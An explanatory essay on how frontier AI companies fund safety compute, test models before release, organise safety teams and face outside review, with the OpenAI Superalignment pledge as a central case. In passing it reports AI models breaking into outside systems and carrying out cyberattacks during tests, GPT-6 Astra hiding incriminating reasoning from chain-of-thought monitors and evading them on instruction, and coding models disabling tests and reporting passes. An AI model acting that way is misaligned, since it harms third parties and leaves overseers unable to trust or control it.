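# How AI companies fund safety work, test their models and submit to outside scrutiny

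## The decisions an AI company makes between training and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and a few other companies build these models and offer them as chatbots, coding tools and services for other businesses. They need compute, the computing power used to train, test, monitor and run models. Compute is expensive, and product teams cannot use the hours that go to safety tests. Before releasing a model to customers, a company must decide how much to spend on these tests, what the results mean and whether to go ahead. Its managers make nearly all of these decisions, often on evidence that few people outside the company have seen.

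### One model from plan to monitoring

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because the company published an account of most of the steps between training and release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is an example of the later steps.

In the first stage, planning, executives usually decide how much compute and how many people the next model gets, and how much of both goes to safety, within limits that the board sets. They know little about the model at this point because it does not yet exist and cannot be tested. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot say in detail beforehand which tests will reveal a dangerous level of ability, and that safety work is hard to fund because it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

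That policy is an example of a safety framework, a company's published rules for which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. Safeguards limit harm from a model, and include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its use and restricting who has access. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability that triggers stricter safeguards, such as the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

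Training has two broad phases: pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and post-training, in which developers shape how it behaves. Research leads run the process day to day and decide whether to continue and under what security. They learn about the model by testing snapshots, which are copies saved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document published with the model to report its tests and safeguards, describes testing both snapshots and a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so gives a better idea of the model's raw abilities. Tests of the early snapshots suggested very strong general abilities.

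Those signs mattered for the next decision, whether employees could start using the model. Internal use means running a model inside the company before the public has it, or without ever releasing it. A model in internal use may write code and operate company systems, so it can do damage long before launch. Anthropic's staff therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, a check of whether the model behaved as its developers intended, before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February. The review was the company's first of this kind and went well, but Anthropic later reported a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and faults in its safety processes that it found only after staff had used the model. OpenAI took a similar step with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which had to be complete before employees could use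 the model.

Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic told reporters that it had no plan to release Model 2, one of many exploratory versions that it trains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff nevertheless used it heavily for coding and other work. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that tested only the models it meant to sell would miss dangerous behavior in the others. SiliconANGLE reported that three Anthropic models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that one of the attacks came from an unreleased model.

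Testing intensifies as release approaches. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Red teaming is a rougher exercise, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave or break its safeguards. Who does the testing affects how much weight a reader can put on the result:

- The developer's own staff have the deepest access and the most context. They also work for the company that wants to launch.
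- A partner brings outside expertise, but the developer picks the partner and agrees the terms. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, name METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which measures hacking ability.
- An independent party has no stake in a favourable answer and can publish an unfavourable one. Anthropic's policy for outside reviewers rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company, as well as teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on work for AI developers.

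Outside reviewers vary in how independent they are of the company. Under the same policy, Anthropic still selects the reviewer, though a separate body of trustees has to approve the choice. The government organisations that tested Mythos Preview before its release do not answer to Anthropic, but the company still chose to give them the model. Any test or review by an outside organisation is a third-party assessment. An audit is a narrower type of assessment that checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information.

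Someone then has to accept whatever risk the safeguards leave. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision, and the board and the trustees usually hear of it afterwards. Decision-makers have far more information than they had at the planning stage, but it is still incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model.

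Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. The company said its safety framework had not required this restriction. The published rules set a minimum, and the decision to go beyond it depended on the judgment of a few managers.

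Other developers' rules have much the same outline. Of the twelve companies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had committed to stop a deployment under some conditions and eight to halt development. The commitments are often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies qualify major steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider", and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

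Staged release lets a company watch a small group of users before it widens access. OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing after concluding that the model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the higher of the two levels in its safety framework. It then opened the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Product and safety managers typically control the pace. A gap of days gives them time to catch flaws that show up quickly, but little chance of catching those that are rare or slow to appear.

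After release, a company decides whether to leave the model alone, tighten its safeguards, restrict some users or withdraw it. Response teams act on automated alerts, user complaints, employee reports and notices from regulators or the press. OpenAI monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Some of the evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. This evidence has become less dependable because Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model. Better behaviour would explain the drop, though poorer visibility into the model's reasoning might account for part of it. OpenAI considers better behaviour the more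 likely explanation, since Astra evaded monitors mainly in tests where researchers had told it to try.

### Three lines inside the company

Nearly everyone in this account works for the same chief executive. Banks and other large firms have faced this problem for decades, and many address it with the three lines model. The standard description comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. In its 2020 version, the teams that build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. A separate risk function advises, monitors and challenges those teams. Internal audit, which reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks, examines the work of both. Regulators and external auditors are outside the three lines.

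The IIA's *Statements of Position*, written mainly for boards, replaced that text in July 2026. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure remained.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill these roles at an AI company. Research leads and product managers are responsible for the risks, under a chief technology or scientific officer. Risk managers and lawyers challenge them, and a chief risk officer alone is accountable for the process. Auditors then test whether the arrangement works, for example by hiring a red team to check whether their colleagues overlooked a danger. Safety researchers are harder to place. They have the expertise to challenge a product team, but Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk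 management.

The IIA warns that people who advise and challenge managers are "never fully independent from management", whatever the organisation chart looks like. This applies directly to the Mythos Preview decision. An alignment reviewer whose findings go to the chief executive may be rigorous and candid, but is still part of management.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk rather than risk itself. Critics add that several layers of control can lead everyone to assume that somebody else has checked, and that a risk team may see only what the product team chooses to show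 it. Schuett therefore claims only that the model should expose some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed.

AI companies' safety frameworks included little of it by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and Anthropic, at 75%, was the only company to describe a comparable post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only what the frameworks describe, so a company may have an audit unit that its framework doesn't mention. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, had such units in 2022, although Schuett judged that auditors at big technology companies often neglected the risks of AI to society.

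### Why the developer's interest and the public's can differ

Even a well-organised company weighs the risks and benefits to itself. An earlier launch brings it revenue, users and standing with investors. If something goes wrong, it bears part of the loss through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and other people bear the rest. For example, criminals might use a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital may never have been a customer of the company that built the model.

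A example with invented figures shows how a developer's interests can differ from the public's. Suppose a month's delay would cost the developer $100 million in profit and its users $50 million in lost benefits. A month of further testing would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, and the developer would pay a tenth of the damage. The delay would then prevent $200 million of expected harm for $150 million, so the public should want it. But the developer would give up $100 million to save only $20 million of its own expected losses, so it launches. If the testing cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm, and the delay would be worthwhile for neither the developer nor the public. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, and the developer usually has the best evidence about that.

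Rivals add to the pressure, and Gomez and colleagues warn that a race between developers can speed up launches and reduce investment in safety. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops may leave the field to careless ones, which it calls a collective action problem. For this reason, its current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In earlier versions, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did.

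The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not bind the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry that frameworks that measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. Companies do sometimes give up early sales, as they did with the limited release of Mythos Preview and the slower release of Astra. In both cases, the company's own tests had found a specific dangerous ability, which is easier to act on than a diffuse or disputed risk.

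### Where these controls came from

From about 2018, technology companies adopted voluntary ethics principles and set up review boards such as Microsoft's Aether Committee. Safety frameworks followed in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy, based on an idea from METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks. Four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

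GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to the companies' frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and they can be fined for breaking it. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague.

Laws of this kind leave most of the choices described above to the company. Disputes over those choices concern three questions: what gets funded when safety and product teams want the same people and compute, how a company tests its products and whether a bad result can delay a launch, and how much outsiders should see. Outside reviewers now range from graders such as the Future of Life Institute, whose recurring AI Safety Index relies largely on published material, supplemented by a company survey, to auditors with access to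 confidential records. One proposal would sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each can justify.

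## How much money, staff and computing power safety work gets

Each team at an AI company depends on executives for staff positions, computing power, priority when chips are short, and early access to the newest models. A safety team needs all four. Without chips, its researchers can write about what might go wrong inside a large model, but they can't run the experiments that would settle the question.

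*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power ...* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, describes how OpenAI allocated computing power in 2023 and 2024. Managers gave each research team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. A team with a new project between reviews could ask for compute beyond its budget, called "flex" compute, and senior managers decided whether to grant it.

Getting computing power sooner can help a safety team as much as getting more of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then halted many research jobs until it could move them to more secure machines. It put safety and alignment work first in line for the move, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so other projects with the same quota had to wait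 longer.

Early access matters because each new model behaves a little differently. For example, Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's, so researchers who had tried a monitoring method only on the predecessor might overestimate how well the method works.

### Why compute is often the tightest limit

A company with money can hire researchers within months, but chips are harder to get. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says OpenAI bet on its text models over Sora, its video model, because sustaining two separate lines of models is very hard when high customer demand limits the compute available. If a product with users can lose out on compute, a research team with no revenue is in a weak position to get it.

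Anthropic disclosed its spending on computing power in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Compute and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the document. On revenue of $4.6 billion and $16.3 billion, that is about $7.3 billion in 2025 and $7.8 billion in the next six months. Huxiu puts Anthropic's future compute commitments at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. These totals don't show how much goes to safety. But one per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $78 million, which explains why managers guard single percentage points.

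Safety research uses a lot of compute when it has to be done on large models. A method for detecting deception may work on a small model but fail on a large one. To check, researchers may have to train several versions of the large model, each with a different hidden flaw, and run the method on all of them. Theoretical work and close study of a small model's internals need far less compute, and more chips do little to help a theorist who lacks colleagues.

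### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The goal was to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than all humans combined, within four years. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many people took this to mean that the new team would get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Shapira described it that way the same month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

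In November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. The team continued under Leike and in December published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, to simulate people trying to supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

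The half-dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Kahn all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

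The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman, and that without Sutskever the team had no one with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. On the first account, the team's compute budget depended on one person's standing in the company. The second account reflects worse on OpenAI, because it means the company failed to provide the compute even while its chief scientist was running the team.

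Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure, and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name.

That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was doing so. It said it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and that the promise had always covered work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence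 alignment, which is much narrower than "AI safety". AI safety can include teaching a current chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI would have done without any pledge.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing resources, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do fewer calculations per hour, so if the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of OpenAI's actual computing power was even lower.

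### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a token amount for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

This example uses invented figures. A company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes its pledge. It uses 100 units in the first year, and its compute then doubles every year. The table shows how many units safety work would receive under four readings of the pledge, with the share of the company's compute in brackets.

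| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

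Under the most generous reading, safety work gets fifteen times as much compute as under the least generous, mostly because the company's compute grows. If it had stayed at 100 units a year, the most generous reading would give only four times as much. The words "secured to date" tied OpenAI's pledge to the compute it had in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's compute as the company grew.

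The New Yorker's 1% to 2% should be compared with the table's first-year column rather than the 1.3%, because the team lasted only ten months. If OpenAI's compute in that year was about what it had secured in July 2023, spreading the promised compute evenly over four years would have given the team roughly 5%, and it got less than half of that. A schedule that left most of the compute to the end would have allowed for 1%, and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little compute for its whole existence without breaking the literal promise.

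### What companies disclose now

Three years after the pledge, outsiders still know little about the size of safety teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused on safety research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's job as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no headcounts, and Google DeepMind gave no figure either.

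Published research is easier to count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers' safety practices through the project AI Lab Watch, listed the companies' technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks. The list ran to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026. It leaves out system cards, papers on hallucination and research aimed at making models more capable.

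| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no safety publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. OpenAI's count was highest in 2024, the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. Papers often come out months after the work is done, and teams other than Superalignment also publish, so the count is a poor guide to what a company is spending in a given year. It also excludes unpublished work and isn't adjusted for company size. Still, differences in size and counting rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap between dozens of publications and none.

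The most specific recent figure for compute comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. This figure is separate from the old pledge, which was also 20%. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The share therefore varies a good deal from one job to another.

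OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and for evaluations, whenever the model can use tools and is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, for example, monitoring would require compute equal to 2% of the total, and if it took up half, 10%. A spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

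OpenAI also said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports the increase but doesn't give its size.

Companies are more open about the money they give to outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers credits for using their models, typically worth up to $1,000. These sums are small compared with one per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for half a year, which was $78 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion, but that money is for health and curing diseases as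 well as "AI resilience", so the total doesn't measure safety spending.

### What should count as safety spending

A company that wanted to publish a full figure for its safety work would first have to decide what to count. Security teams prevent theft of the model and stop it from getting into other people's computers. Content moderators deal with abusive or illegal use. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, and reliability engineers reduce ordinary mistakes. All four groups can fairly claim to make a model safer, so a company that counts them all can report a large total.

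One developer might report using 20% of its compute for safety, with 8 percentage points for moderation, 6 for security, 4 for reliability and 2 for alignment research. A second developer with the same total compute could report 5%, all for alignment research. The second would use two and a half times as much compute on the problem Superalignment was meant to solve, but would appear less committed to safety because its reported total is a quarter as large.

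Some work counts as both safety research and product development. In August 2026, OpenAI described measures that included training models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. Alignment researchers worry about a coding model that disables a test and then reports that the test passed, and customers will pay for a model that doesn't do this.

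A stricter definition would count only work that the company would not have funded for commercial reasons. It would include most research on supervising models far more capable than any on sale, but exclude much ordinary reliability work. This is a reasonable way to judge how much a company will give up for safety, though outsiders would have to guess what the company would otherwise have done. It does not measure well how protected the public is, since a safeguard works just as well if it also attracts customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as downplaying the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic had a reason to do so in a document for investors, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what it spends.

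Better records would partly show how much computing power safety work gets. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log details of all their computing jobs, such as the chip-hours, type of chip, model and purpose, and publish the totals by category. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly separates research that makes models more capable from everything else. In their invented examples, this capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. A company could make that change without giving safety researchers any more computing power, so the published totals would need a separate category for safety work.

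Precision would be a problem too. Dean and Larsen argue that companies could game the basic version of their scheme, and that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but an error of six points of total compute would be several times the 1% or 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received.

### A fixed share or a budget that follows the risk

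A safety team with a fixed share of a company's resources would not have to argue for its chips again every quarter, so it could plan experiments that take more than a year. Outsiders would have one number to check. The share would also fund research on dangers that no test has yet found in a model, which a budget based on identified risks tends to neglect.

But the size of a danger isn't proportional to a company's compute. In the illustration above, 20% of each year's compute rises from 20 units to 160, and a team of 25 might have no good use for the extra compute. Automation weakens this objection, because AI models can increasingly run experiments with little human help, and OpenAI lists "automating alignment" among its safety projects. Relabelling is a greater problem, because a manager who must reach 20% can get there by counting reliability work as safety work.

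After the Superalignment team ended, Altman and Brockman favoured something closer to funding safety work according to identified risks. They spoke of "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about later ones. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 shows what this approach can do. After tests suggested that the model might have a critical level of hacking ability, the company extended its monitoring and accepted delays to its own research. Anyone setting a fixed quota for safety work a year earlier could not have foreseen that need.

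In the weeks before that response, OpenAI had aimed its monitoring mainly at the jobs it considered riskiest, leaving some training and other use of models with tools uncovered. It broadened the coverage after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Looking for risks also takes staff and compute, so a company that spends little on looking for them will find few that need further work.

OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team a fixed share of compute, although the episode is sometimes cited as proof that fixed shares fail. The team's compute stayed in the ordinary quarterly budget, where executives weighed it against their other priorities. The promise that failed had no schedule, no agreed way of measuring it and nobody outside management to enforce it.

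A guaranteed minimum with a variable budget on top would avoid the main weaknesses of using either alone. The minimum would support research into problems that current tests can't detect, and the variable part would support monitoring and safeguards as tests find specific dangers. The evidence doesn't favour 20% over 5% or 10% as the minimum. The terms matter more than the percentage. The minimum should be a share of the company's current compute, on current chips, for a stated list of work. Executives should need the board's consent to cut it, because otherwise they can refuse the chips as easily as OpenAI's managers refused the flex requests.

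## Separate safety teams or safety staff inside product teams

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 and moved the researchers into its wider research division. Critics took this as further proof that the company wasn't serious about safety. But several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic" (*Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, 2024). Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all reorganised their safety or ethics staff since 2020, mostly by moving them closer to the people who build the models.

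### How the two designs work

A separate safety team has its own head and budget and reports directly to senior executives or the board. Embedded safety staff work inside a research or product group, and that group's managers assign their work and assess their performance. In the three lines model, a separate team resembles the risk function that challenges the builders, while embedded staff are among the builders.

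Suppose a company is six weeks from launching an AI agent that can use a web browser. If the safety team is separate from the product team, the head of safety decides what to test and can look for dangers the product manager never asked about. The safety team sees every product, so it may notice that the browser agent and a new coding model share a weakness. Its head can object without the product manager's permission, although the company's release rules determine whether the objection has any effect.

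The main problem with a separate team is that it may get involved too late. If the product group brings it the agent in the fifth week, the design is already settled, and the remaining options are to add a filter or delay the launch. The head of safety then has to take the disagreement to a senior executive, who hears one group asking for more time and another asking to launch.

An embedded safety engineer would have been in the design meetings from the first week. The engineer could suggest that the agent ask users before it buys anything, a feature that is easier to build early than to add later. But the product manager sets the engineer's priorities and writes the engineer's performance review. The engineer can object only to that manager, who has a deadline to meet and might move the engineer to fixing bugs in the last week. Senior executives would probably never learn about the disagreement.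 Also, nobody compares risks across products unless the company gives someone that job.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team had its own leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but it belonged to the research division under Jeff Dean, who also oversaw much of Google's work on language models. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment immediately. Google called this a resignation, but Gebru said she was fired. Dean told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and didn't meet Google's standard for publication.

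In February 2021, Google put its responsible-AI researchers under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who reported to Dean. It dismissed Mitchell the same week, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching old emails for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. The team was separate from the product groups throughout, but its research still needed approval from the division whose technology it criticised. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams again, from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the company builds its models.

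Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) describes a recording in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the 2022 change to the team. He said that Microsoft was moving more of the work into individual product teams and that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

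An earlier episode suggests that the team could raise problems but could not insist on a particular solution. Its members warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists, and proposed blocking requests that named living artists. According to Schiffer and Newton, Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

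Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four years after creating it. Most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted these staff closer to where its core products are developed and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The team had already lost people in layoffs, and according to press reports, it had little autonomy and needed long negotiations before it could put its ideas into practice.

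Microsoft and Meta were both cutting costs, so their stated reasons may be only part of the explanation. Moving specialists into product groups preserves their expertise, unlike laying them off, and Microsoft did both to the same team within six months.

### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI about as capable as a human at most tasks. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and announced that OpenAI was breaking up the team. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and reassigned the other members to various teams, Quartz reported.

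Brundage wanted to work on AI policy outside the industry and had found it hard to publish on every important topic from inside OpenAI. Fortune (2024) noted a similar earlier dispute, in which Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Once the team was gone, it was less clear who should tell OpenAI's executives that the company wasn't ready, although an economist could still study AI's effect on jobs from almost any department.

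The number of safety staff depends heavily on which jobs are included. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. In 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Kolter described teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, investigations and rules for model behavior, and said other teams had taken on some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness research. OpenAI could have increased its total safety staff while losing many of the people who studied the risks of much more powerful AI.

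The Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. Achiam became chief futurist and left that July. Mission Alignment's work differed from that of Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling superintelligence, though Gizmodo treats it as Superalignment's successor. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how much of that research continued.

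Also in 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Two years earlier, Holmes had worried that OpenAI's structure after Superalignment put more power directly under Altman. Reporting directly to the chief executive can expose a safety team to commercial pressure, but ending that arrangement adds another manager between the team and the final decision.

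The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. The safety teams now reported to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by Zeff, a Wired reporter, that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen said the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

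Heidecke's job had included alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, as Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. After the merger, one executive, Glaese, was responsible both for some of the research that produces new models and for the teams that look for dangers in them. Glaese came from alignment and may argue more strongly for safety than a typical research manager would. A successor with a different background would have the same powers and might use them differently.

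### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, and had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

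OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) then corrected an earlier version of its story and apologised. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had held the post only since February, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), an IT company's summary of the Financial Times report. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its account when Constantin updated the article later on 18 August.

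The two sides agree on quite a lot:

- OpenAI still does preparedness work.
- Different senior people are responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk.

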